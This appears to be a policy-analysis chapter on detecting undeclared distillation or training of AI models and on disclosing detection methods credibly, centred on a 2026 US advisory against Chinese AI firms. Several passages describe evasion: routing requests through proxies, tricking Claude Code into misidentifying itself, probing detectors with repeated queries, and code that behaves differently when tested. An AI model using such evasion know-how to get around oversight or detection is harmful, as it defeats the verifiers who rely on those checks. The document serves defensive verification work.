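On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed accusation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies.

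| Company | Period | American models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Many, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Better coding, customer service and image creation |
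| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of data |

The agencies claim that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

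They describe the alleged tactics in some detail. The companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case the American company had tampered with them. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

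The agencies publish much less evidence for these claims. The entry on DeepSeek lists twelve source models and nine kinds of skill or task, but contains no account records, sample requests or count of exchanges. The only document it cites is DeepSeek's own technical report, for the training cost. The agencies also do not explain how they know what the Chinese government was aware of.

The accusation appears to rest on records of who used the American models, perhaps combined with other intelligence. The agencies discuss accounts, subscriptions and routes, but report no weight comparison or similarity score for the models they say resulted from this use. The list for Moonshot AI also suggests this. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for one Google model, as if someone had copied labels from usage records. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model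 that Moonshot could have downloaded without anyone's permission.

The agencies were more open about how to catch distillers. They advised American companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. Evaders can read this advice too, so the advisory disclosed some detection techniques to them while withholding the measurements that might have persuaded third states.

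### Source models that came too late

Outsiders can check the advisory's chronology, and part of it is inconsistent with the models' release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models DeepSeek allegedly used to train them came out after both. The table compares the release dates of the main DeepSeek versions with those of the listed models whose names are unambiguous.

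| DeepSeek version | Release | Listed American models that had come out since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (both already available) |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

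The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI sold no models under exactly those names. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

If "V3" includes every later version up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used all of these models, though it would have had very little time to use some of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out about two weeks before V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as an experimental version of V3.2. The advisory's dates would still be inconsistent, because the agencies say DeepSeek did its distilling between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025.

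MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's alleged sources, in November. The claim makes sense only if the agencies also meant the updated M2.1, released in December.

These mismatches do not show that the charge is false. The agencies may have listed every model DeepSeek's accounts ever used, including those used after the training in question, or put the wrong end date on the campaign. But a reader cannot tell a drafting error from a mistake in the evidence without seeing that evidence.

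### China's reply and what outsiders can test

China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China" and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Four of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

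Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that Mao did not address the claims about individual companies, the routing of requests or the shared subscriptions. Stan called the reply "a diplomatic answer to a technical document" and knew of no detailed rebuttal from the companies either. The companies could have answered some points without seeing any secret evidence; DeepSeek, for instance, could have objected to the dates. But a company cannot check whether the agencies have linked the right accounts to it unless it knows which accounts they mean.

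Outsiders can test some of the advisory's claims. Anyone can look for resellers that offer Claude in China. If researchers can still get answers from the American models, they can also download the accused companies' open-weight models and test them with SCOUT, which identifies a model's teacher from its habits of phrasing. A match with Claude would make the accusation more credible.

It would not show how the resemblance arose. The internet is full of text written by AI models, and a developer can train on it without opening an account. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot check how many exchanges there were, who was behind the accounts or what the Chinese government knew, so they must trust the agencies, the American AI companies or both.

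### What secrecy has cost elsewhere

Accusations based partly on secret evidence can remain in dispute for decades. In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by fungi as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos had described a sticky "yellow rain" that made people ill. The US government published some laboratory results and interview summaries but kept part of its intelligence classified.

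Scientists outside the government studied the evidence they could get. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen, and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in swarms. In a 1987 article in *Foreign Policy*, "Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses", Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson used declassified documents to show that American investigators sent to Southeast Asia could not confirm the refugees' reports.

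The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some analysts still defend it. The critics could explain the spots, but they could not rule out supporting evidence in the classified files. This secrecy made the charge hard to disprove but did little to persuade doubters. State A would be in a similar position if B refuted A's published evidence and A replied that it had other evidence.

In court, an accuser who keeps a method secret can lose the whole case. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for images of child sexual abuse, and ran it for about two weeks. It used a hacking tool to find visitors' real internet addresses. In *United States v. Michaud*, one of the resulting prosecutions, the defence received part of the tool's code and asked for the rest, including the part that broke into the browser. The judge accepted that the government had reasons to withhold the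 code, but also that the defendant needed it for a fair trial, so he excluded the evidence the tool had produced. In March 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges rather than reveal the code.

Judges in many other Playpen cases did not require the full code, and the government won numerous convictions. A government can therefore keep its method secret and still win if the people judging the case accept a partial explanation. No court can order State A to disclose its method, but third states can do what the judge did and disregard any evidence that State B has had no chance to examine.

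Secrecy can also cast lasting doubt on work that was probably sound. Around 2000 the United States adopted standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. The NSA had supplied a "seed" for each of several standard curves, and a public formula turned each seed into the numbers that define its curve. Anyone could repeat that calculation, but the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. Critics feared that it had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. State A could cheat in the same way with its probe sets.

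In October 2026, Anthropic reported in "Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins" that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. That origin makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the result by reproducing it in "The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed" (2026). People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered the seeds coming from one. The NSA could have avoided much of the suspicion and searching by publishing the procedure at the start. A could likewise record how it chooses its probes and publish a commitment to that record before it examines any model.

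### A secret search followed by a public test

A government can use a secret method to identify a suspicious model, then build its public case with a different method that everyone can repeat, so that nobody has to trust the secret one. If the second method finds nothing, the government makes no accusation.

Nuclear inspectors already work with intelligence agencies in this way. Acton (2014) explains in *International Verification and Intelligence* that the agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while other governments regard the inspectors as legitimate and let them visit the site. The inspectors can then confirm or disprove the allegation.

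In April 2008, for example, American officials published intelligence that a building Israel had bombed in the Syrian desert the previous September had been a nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors visited in June and took samples that contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from Israeli missiles. The agency could check that explanation against the particles, and considered it unlikely. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

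The American agencies could have done something similar in 2026. After using access records to choose six companies, they could have run a published distillation test on the companies' open-weight models and released the scores. The records would have stayed secret, but Chinese laboratories could have checked the test and its scores.

The public test has to be strong, because third states may give the secret search no credit. Suppose again that A screens 1,000 models, of which 5 break the agreement, and that its secret method flags 4 of these and about 10 innocent ones. A then applies a public test that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent models. If the two methods make independent mistakes, the share of guilty models among those that fail both is

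(4 × 0.8) / (4 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 97%

A third state that ignores the secret method has to treat the accused model like any of the 1,000. It would calculate

(5 × 0.8) / (5 × 0.8 + 995 × 0.01) ≈ 29%

A's own analysts could be nearly certain while that third state still thought the model was probably innocent. For the third state to be about 98% sure that the model was guilty, the public test would need a false positive rate of 0.01%. Nobody could demonstrate such a low rate by trial, since that would mean testing about 30,000 innocent models without an error. A test whose false positive rate can be calculated, such as the one based on the order of the training data, can reach 0.01%. But that test can only prove that two models are related, and A is accusing B on the grounds that the models are unrelated.

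A should also choose its public test before running one. Otherwise, analysts who already believe a model came from undeclared training may try published methods until one supports their belief. A can prevent suspicion of this by first publishing a commitment to the model's name, the test and the threshold. It should also admit that a secret method drew its attention to the model, so that nobody thinks it chose the model at random.

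Even a good public test can reveal something about the secret method, because evaders can study which models A chooses to examine. Britain had a similar problem in the Second World War when it located enemy convoys by reading coded messages. Before attacking, it often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the convoy so that the ships' crews would think the aircraft had found them. A can address the problem more easily, and without deception, by also running the public test on some randomly chosen models and publishing all the results.

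### When there is no public test

A secret search is most useful for finding models that evaders have altered to pass the published tests, but a published test will not support an accusation against those models. Secret screening followed by a public test therefore works best against careless violators, where it mainly saves time by showing analysts where to look. Against a careful evader, A may have a secret finding that it cannot support in public.

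In some cases there is no suitable test even if the violator has taken no precautions:

- If a state has not released the model or let outsiders query it, they have nothing to examine.
- If a developer distilled the model from another one that it never released, examiners cannot compare the two.
- If the dispute is about the amount of computation, the public estimates may be too uncertain to show that a training run crossed the threshold.

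The last of these gaps matters most for State A. It can publish a comparison showing no sign that B's model descends from the older public one, but the comparison does not establish how much computation the company used. A's best evidence of that might be an intercepted message about the company's chips, which it could not publish without exposing the source.

A would then need evidence that only B can supply. Without mentioning the message, A could use the weight comparison to justify a request for the company's training logs and saved copies of the weights, or for an inspection. Honest records could clear the company, as Upstage's records helped it in South Korea. If B refused, third states could see the refusal for themselves, though an innocent state might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets. A could also let a neutral body examine the secret evidence, or say nothing in public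 and keep watching the company's next models.

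## Releasing the method in stages

State A can also choose when to reveal its method. It can keep the method secret while it examines models that are already public, so that evaders cannot practise against it. It can then publish the method so that State B and third states can check the results themselves.

### Released weights cannot change

Delay is useful because a company cannot recall or alter copies of a model's weights that other people have already downloaded. If a tester reveals its method two years later, anyone can run it on those copies and reproduce the original scores. Companies trying to evade detection can apply what they learn only to models they have not yet released.

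A has to show that its copy is genuine, or B could claim that A altered the file before examining it. The simplest protection is for universities and companies in several countries to download every major model on the day of its release and publish its hash.

A model that outsiders can reach only through its maker's servers is not frozen in this way, because B can change or withdraw it at any time. A then keeps only the answers it has already collected. Frozen weights also help less if the maker removed the traces before release, for example by re-distillation. Even so, a better test in five years may find traces that every current test misses.

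### A sequence of disclosures

| What A does | Who learns what | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a commitment to the method | Everyone learns that a fixed method exists, but not what it is | A publishes many commitments and later reveals only the convenient one |
| Examines models and collects findings | Only A's analysts know the results | Violators keep using their models while A waits |
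| Briefs vetted laboratories | A few outside specialists learn the algorithm and receive a practice key | Somebody leaks the algorithm or steals it |
| Publishes the algorithm, threshold and error rates with its first accusation | Everyone learns everything except the key | Evaders start practising with keys of their own |
| Reveals the key it used | Everyone can repeat the examination | A keeps postponing this, or evaders learn from the old key how to beat the next |
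| Switches to a new key and commits to it | Everyone learns that the key has changed | The new key is too similar to the old one |

A benefits most from secrecy while it is collecting findings. If it accused each violator immediately, the others would have time to react, so it should gather several cases and announce them together. Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, similarly delays its bans on cheating players because the makers of cheating software would learn from an immediate ban which version had just been detected.

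The laboratories' job is to find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. A sceptical outside laboratory would probably have found the mistake behind Sionic AI's false alarm about Upstage within a week. Each laboratory should choose models that it knows have no undeclared training, run the method on them, and try to evade the method with the practice key.

Publishing the algorithm can be the most damaging stage of release. If evaders can beat A's method without the key, as they usually could with LLMPrint, A should examine every model it cares about before making its first accusation, because the method may be of little use afterwards.

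A often has no reason to wait between accusing B and revealing the key. If all the models A examined are open-weight, A already has copies and can publish the key the same day. Waiting makes sense only if A is still using the same key elsewhere, for instance on models it can reach only through their makers' servers. Until A publishes the key, B can study the algorithm but cannot repeat the examination.

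### What a commitment proves

To make a commitment, A writes down the algorithm, the threshold, the reference models and the key in a document d. It then publishes the code

c = H(r ‖ d)

Here r is a long random number, ‖ means that A joins r and d into one file, and H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit code. The random number prevents B from guessing the contents of d and checking each guess against the code. When A reveals r and d, anyone can recompute c. To cheat, A would have to prepare two different documents with the same code, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

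The date of the commitment matters as much as the code. If A published c before B's company released its model, A cannot have adjusted the method to fit that model. But if A published c afterwards, it could have tried many combinations of probes and thresholds on the model and committed to the one that indicated undeclared training. A late commitment shows only that A hasn't changed the method since making it.

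For models that are already public, A can let chance choose the probes. It commits to a secret number s and to a rule for making probes. It then waits for a public random number b, such as the result of a lottery draw that the document names in advance, and generates the probe set from both:

probes = G(s, b)

A did not know b when it committed, so it could not pick the probes. Evaders cannot work out the probes because they do not know s. A could still have tuned the algorithm and threshold beforehand, so outsiders should also check how the method performs on other models.

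A could still cheat by publishing 100 commitments, each to a different probe set, and revealing only the one that flagged B's model. A should therefore enter its commitments in a numbered public register and promise to reveal all of them by a stated date. Outsiders would then also see the 99 probe sets that did not flag the model.

No commitment can show that a method is accurate. If A fixes a biased method in advance, it is still biased.

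### Retesting Olympic samples

Since the 2004 Athens Olympics, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept athletes' samples so that laboratories can retest them with better methods. The time limit was originally eight years and, according to the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*, has been ten since Rio 2016.

| Games | Tests at the time | Positive at the time | Samples retested | Cases from retests |
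|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | About 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | About 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

The figures for the original tests come from Wassong's *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (2026). The figure of 65 cases for the Beijing retests is the IOC's count from August 2017, as given in Deutsche Sporthochschule Köln's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*; Wassong's table has 54. The London retest figures come from *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), by the International Testing Agency, which now runs the programme.

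The retests of London samples found about ten times as many violations as the tests during the Games, partly because the retesters concentrated on risky sports and countries and on athletes about whom they had other information. But most of the London cases involved steroids that laboratories could not have found in 2012. The new test detects long-term metabolites, breakdown products that stay in the body long after the steroid has gone. Athletes who had timed their doping to pass the old test could not prepare for the new one.

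Retests of samples from the two Games caught 61 weightlifters, 34 of them medallists, according to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*. Retests uncovered 57% of the 134 violations that changed medal results at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012, according to a figure cited in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025).

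The drawback of retesting is that justice comes late. The IOC withdrew 31 medals from London and reallocated 46, but reallocation is not automatic, and the IOC waits until all appeals are over. As recently as October 2026, the ITA announced a ruling that disqualified a Belarusian wrestler's results from Rio 2016. Westmattelmann and colleagues describe a survey of 146 elite athletes, who rated retesting as only moderately effective. The athletes stressed that nobody can give back the "lost moments", such as the medal ceremony and the publicity, and that any money usually falls short.

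Cases brought late can also fail. After re-examining samples from the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, the IOC charged 43 athletes, and Wassong reports that 30 of them won their appeals. Investigators had concluded that Russian officials swapped dirty urine for clean, but this was hard to prove against each athlete. Published hashes protect model files against this kind of substitution.

It is less certain that retesting deters anyone. Westmattelmann and colleagues simulated athletes who weigh the certainty of punishment against its delay, and assumed that stored samples become easier to read as tests improve. In their regression, moving from the lightest retesting programme to the heaviest raises the share of athletes caught from about 0.4% to 2.2%, but lowers the share who dope by only about 1.5 percentage points. Even that estimate is shaky, because the regression implies that about 43% of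 athletes dope under ordinary conditions, while the simulation itself gave 26%.

State A should expect a similar pattern, in which it finds many more violations but deters few. It should keep a copy of every major open-weight model and retest them all whenever a better method appears. It also has to allow for the extra false alarms that retesting produces. If A applies one new method a year, and each has a 1% false positive rate and makes mistakes independently of the others, about 10% of innocent models will fail at least one test within ten years.

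Delay does more harm in AI than in sport, since a model can be out of date within a year or two. By the time A makes its case, B's company may have gained all the advantage it would get from the undeclared training. An innocent company may also have deleted the logs that would clear it by then. An agreement could deal with the problem of deleted logs by requiring developers to keep their records for a fixed number of years and barring accusations after that.

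A laboratory that A has vetted and briefed could use its inside knowledge to help an evader, as a trusted specialist did in sport. Grigory Rodchenkov ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory and helped develop tests for long-term steroid traces. He also mixed a steroid cocktail for Russian athletes that he had designed to leave the body quickly.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers often disclose flaws in stages. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to write a patch, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has used a deadline of 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits up to 30 more days so that users can install the patch. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it has allowed seven days. In 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week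 of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details.

Deadlines exist because software makers may otherwise be slow to release patches. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated in 2010 that public disclosure made them about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Disclosing a software flaw does bring attacks. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for about ten months, on average, before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A patch also shows attackers where to look, even if nobody explains it. In an earlier study with computers set up as bait, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a software maker patched a flaw that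 had been secret until then.

Publishing a flaw or a detector lets people exploit information they could not have discovered themselves. Once a flaw is public, millions of users can protect themselves by installing the patch. If A publishes a detector, however, evaders can adapt at once, and A has to supply a new key or a new method to repair the damage. A should therefore have a tested replacement ready before it publishes, just as Project Zero prefers to wait for a patch before publishing a flaw.

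The main attraction of publishing a detector late is that it can still be used to examine released models that nobody can update. With software flaws, the main drawback of publishing is that computers nobody updates remain open to attack for years.

A fixed deadline would be useful in forensics too, because a government that sets its own date can keep moving it. Soghoian (2026) makes a related complaint in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He thinks the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it discovers favors secrecy, and he doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A could put the date for revealing its key in the public register, next to the commitment. If A hasn't revealed the key by then, third states should give the finding less weight.

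### The encryption warning of December 2026

Two releases of findings about encryption, days apart, show how much depends on what the public gets to see. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that in November 2026 Anthropic privately shared results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, with a group of outside cryptographers and the US government. Anthropic then published the results on 30 November, and experts could read the work and explain that it did not threaten encryption in use. Knodel thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting had a drawback in this case, since rumours of a far worse discovery had been circulating for days.

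On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some encryption in current use. They did not describe the discoveries, and said that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight companies endorsed the government's guidance that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which also gives no technical detail. The advice surprised Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, because the recommended methods are all relatively new.

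Readers immediately tried to work out the secret from the advice. The NSA had told operators to look for certain methods in their systems, including all elliptic curves except two large ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list includes the popular 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, but not RSA, an older method. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

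Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA with long keys, so Hurst would have expected to see them again with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the new guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken.

More hints followed. According to Soghoian, Schneier later added a note saying a reliable source had told him that one of the 256-bit curves was broken, and the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume RSA was affected too. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST issued a statement that names no algorithms. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He fears that panic will lead to a hasty upgrade that takes important systems offline.

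Officials had good reason to hold back an attack on systems that nobody has yet replaced. But the partial release gave attackers a list of places to look, while everyone else had to plan an expensive change based on guesses. State A could make the same mistake without publishing anything about its method. If it suddenly asked allies to record the probability of every word that new models produce, evaders would suspect a test like LLMPrint. Before A sends such a request, it should show the text to specialists who don't know the method and ask them what they can infer.

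A can also make requests less revealing by changing them on a regular schedule, whether or not anything has happened. This helps because, as Hurst's doubts illustrate, advice that would have looked the same anyway is weak evidence of a new discovery.

### Five levels of access to a detector

Stages can differ in who gets access as well as when. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes five levels of access to programs that detect deepfakes, which are images, sound or video made or altered with AI. The table lists these levels from most open to most closed, with the nearest equivalent of each in model forensics.

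| Access to the deepfake detector | What a forger can do | Counterpart in model forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the finished detector | Adjust a fake until it passes, and train better forgery tools against the detector | A publishes the algorithm and the current key |
| Anyone can submit unlimited queries | Submit slightly different versions until one passes | A runs a website that checks any model |
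| Anyone can read the design, but not download the trained detector | Rebuild it, with skill, data and computing power | A publishes the algorithm and withholds the key |
| Approved users can submit queries | Steal or borrow an approved user's account | Vetted laboratories send models to A and receive scores |
| Only the owner can use it | Nothing directly, and the forger may not know that it exists | A keeps everything secret |

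Unlimited queries are more dangerous than they look. A detector that catches 99.9% of fakes will let one through after 1,000 variations on average, as Leibowicz and colleagues point out. If a method misses a share m of altered models and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of q attempts passes is

1 − (1 − m)^q

LLMPrint missed 3.3% of the models altered by evaders who knew only its general idea. With ten queries, such an evader would have about a 29% chance of success. A should therefore limit how many models each laboratory can submit and look for series of nearly identical ones. Where it can, it should also report only a verdict, because an exact score shows an evader whether the last change helped.

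The five levels come from reasoning and three workshops with ten specialists, not from experiments. Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that withholding the trained detector may greatly increase the effort an evader needs. LLMPrint is a counterexample, but TrFP, whose secret texts defeated the evaders, supports the conclusion. Leibowicz and colleagues were also thinking of many forgers with little skill, whom even modest obstacles would stop. The evader that matters most to A is a government, which could rebuild a published design or steal an approved user's password.

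Keeping a detector private does not make it accurate. In Facebook's $1 million contest to detect deepfakes, the entry that did best on the company's own test videos was right about 83% of the time. On videos from real users, that entry was right about 57% of the time and the best entry only 65%, where guessing would give 50%, although nobody had made those videos to fool the contestants. Whoever runs a detector should test even their most secret method on models that other people made.

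Using a detector also gives away information. If a website immediately removes a forged video, the forger knows it was detected and can try again. A delayed response that does not identify the video reveals much less, and overall statistics reveal almost nothing. A could publish a yearly count of suspicious models without naming any. This would warn other governments about the size of the problem but not support an accusation.

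Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing detectors widely enough for researchers to improve them and defenders to use them, but not so widely that every forger can practise against them. They would save the best detectors for the most important cases and give weaker ones to more people. A could divide its methods similarly. Everyone could use a published weight comparison such as Centered Residual Signatures for routine screening, while A reserved a strong behavioural test for models that might justify an accusation.

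### Noticing that evaders have learned the method

When evaders learn to beat a verifier's detection method, the verifier will find fewer violations. It would also find fewer if governments had started to obey the agreement, so it can't tell from the drop alone that its method has been beaten.

To tell the difference, a separate team can take models whose history it knows, disguise them with the newest tricks from papers and online forums, and mix them with the models that A's analysts screen. Suppose the method normally misses 5% of these test models and the team plants 30 every three months. If A investigates whenever the analysts miss five or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1.6% of rounds. If the true miss rate rises to 20%, A will notice in about 74% of rounds, so it would probably know within six months.

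Planted models reveal only the tricks that the team knows. To detect other tricks, A can compare the results of two methods that work differently, such as a weight comparison and a behavioural test. Suppose the weight comparison identified 40 copied models last year and the behavioural test also recognised 36 of them. If the behavioural test recognises only 20 of the 40 that the weight comparison identifies this year, its detection rate on real models has apparently fallen from 90% to 50%, and somebody may have learned to evade it.

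The overlap also gives an estimate of how many models both methods missed. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish. If one method identifies n₁ models, the other identifies n₂, and m models appear on both lists, the total is about

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With 40 models on one list, 25 on the other and 20 on both, the formula gives a total of about 50. Together the two methods have found 45 models, so about five remain undetected. The formula assumes that evading one method does not make a model more likely to evade the other. Skilled evaders will try to beat both, so the true total is probably higher. False positives on either list would also distort the estimate.

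After revealing a key, A can still use it to detect deception by running the old probes alongside the new ones. If a model looks unrelated to its supposed parent on the old probes but closely related on the new ones, somebody has probably trained it to pass the old test. The attacks on TrFP left a pattern like this. A model altered to fake a family relationship would show the reverse. Either contrast would be evidence of deliberate deception, which a single score can't provide.

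### Replacing the method

A new key is the easiest replacement, but it helps only if practice with the old keys does not help someone pass with the new one. A can check this by having a team train models to pass with every key A has already revealed, then testing those models with the new key. If most of them pass, A needs a new algorithm.

A government should keep a second detection method in reserve, of a different type from the one in use. If evaders have learned to change a model's answers, another set of questions may fail for the same reason, while a comparison of weights may still work. The government should test the reserve method, measure its error rates and publish a commitment to it before it is needed. If it produces a new method in the middle of a dispute, it will look as if it went searching for the answer it wanted.

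Cryptographers also plan for failure. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes from the December warning that readiness depends on being able to switch algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. But switching takes years when millions of systems depend on the old algorithm. Matishak and Martin note that a presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish their switch. A can change its own detector in a day, but third states will need time to check the new one before they trust its results.

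Replacing a method does not cancel the findings A made with it, and A can check them by running the new method on the stored copies. Sometimes the new method will give a different result. A should publish those cases too, including any in which it accused a company that now appears innocent.

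## Placing the method in escrow

Businesses that depend on another company's software often ask it to deposit the source code with an escrow agent, who hands the code over only if the company stops supporting the product. State A could similarly deposit its detection method with a panel that State B also accepts. The panel would test the method, run it on the disputed model, and publish the result and the error rates, but not the method. IAEA inspectors already receive confidential evidence from governments, but this panel's job would be harder because it would have to measure how often a technique goes wrong.

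### From deposit to verdict

1. A deposits the code, the key, the reference models, the threshold and its own error records, including every model the method got wrong. It also publishes a commitment to the deposit, so that it cannot swap the code later.
2. The panel collects test models of known origin. B chooses some of them and A chooses none.
3. Both states sign a statement of how many errors the method may make and what the panel will publish.
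4. The panel replaces the models' names with random numbers and adds the disputed model to the pile.
5. Technicians who do not know which model is which run the code on all of them, using computers with no outside connection.
6. The panel matches the numbers to the names and counts the errors. If the method made too many, the panel announces that and gives no verdict on B's model.
7. If the method passed, the panel publishes the verdict, the error rates, the list of test models and any dissenting opinion.

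A must not be able to withdraw after step 5. Otherwise the public would hear only about the methods that passed.

Hiding B's model in the pile guards against code that behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. A's code could give correct results for the test models but flag any model it identified as B's. Since B's model is public, the code could identify it from a few weights. The panel can prevent this by shuffling the neurons and rescaling the weights of every model in the pile. If these changes break A's method, it was too fragile to support an accusation.

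The disguise does not hide a model's shape or vocabulary, so many of the test models should match B's in both. The panel can easily arrange this by fine-tuning them from the older public model that B's company says it used.

### How many models the panel needs

If a method's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n innocent models is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that p is below 1%, the panel needs enough innocent models that a method with a 1% rate would have at most a 5% chance of flagging none of them. This requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299, which the rule of thumb approximates as 300.

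A test that allows no errors is hard on good methods too. The panel can allow one or two false alarms and still support the same claim if it uses more models:

| False alarms allowed | Innocent models needed | Chance that a method with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The panel must choose a row before the test. It should also limit how many revised methods A can submit. A method with a 1% rate has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if A submits ten such methods, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

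The kind of test model matters more than the number. Because A's evidence is the absence of a relationship, the innocent models in this test are real descendants of public models. Heavily retrained descendants are harder to recognise than lightly fine-tuned ones. Suppose a method wrongly flags one in five heavily retrained descendants and makes no errors on the others. If only 3 of the 299 test models are heavily retrained, the method has a 51% chance of passing (0.8³). The panel would then report a false positive rate below 1%, even though the rate is 20% for companies that really did retrain an old model heavily.

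If the accusation were copying, the innocent models would be unrelated ones. The hard cases would be models that resemble each other for another reason, such as a shared teacher, a common ancestor or, as with some of the models in *TokenPrint*, shared training data.

The panel should therefore report a separate error rate for the kind of model B says it has. If it tested 59 such models without a false alarm, it could report that the rate is below 5%. The panel can make these models itself. Retraining a model with 8 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOP, so 59 such runs would occupy the 16-chip cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored for about six weeks. Light fine-tuning takes far less compute, and the panel could make 300 models with 100 million tokens each in about a day.

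These models also have to differ from one another. If the panel makes them in families of m similar models, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a family, then n models are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 models in 30 families of ten, with ρ = 0.5, that is about 55, and a perfect result would only show a rate below about 5%.

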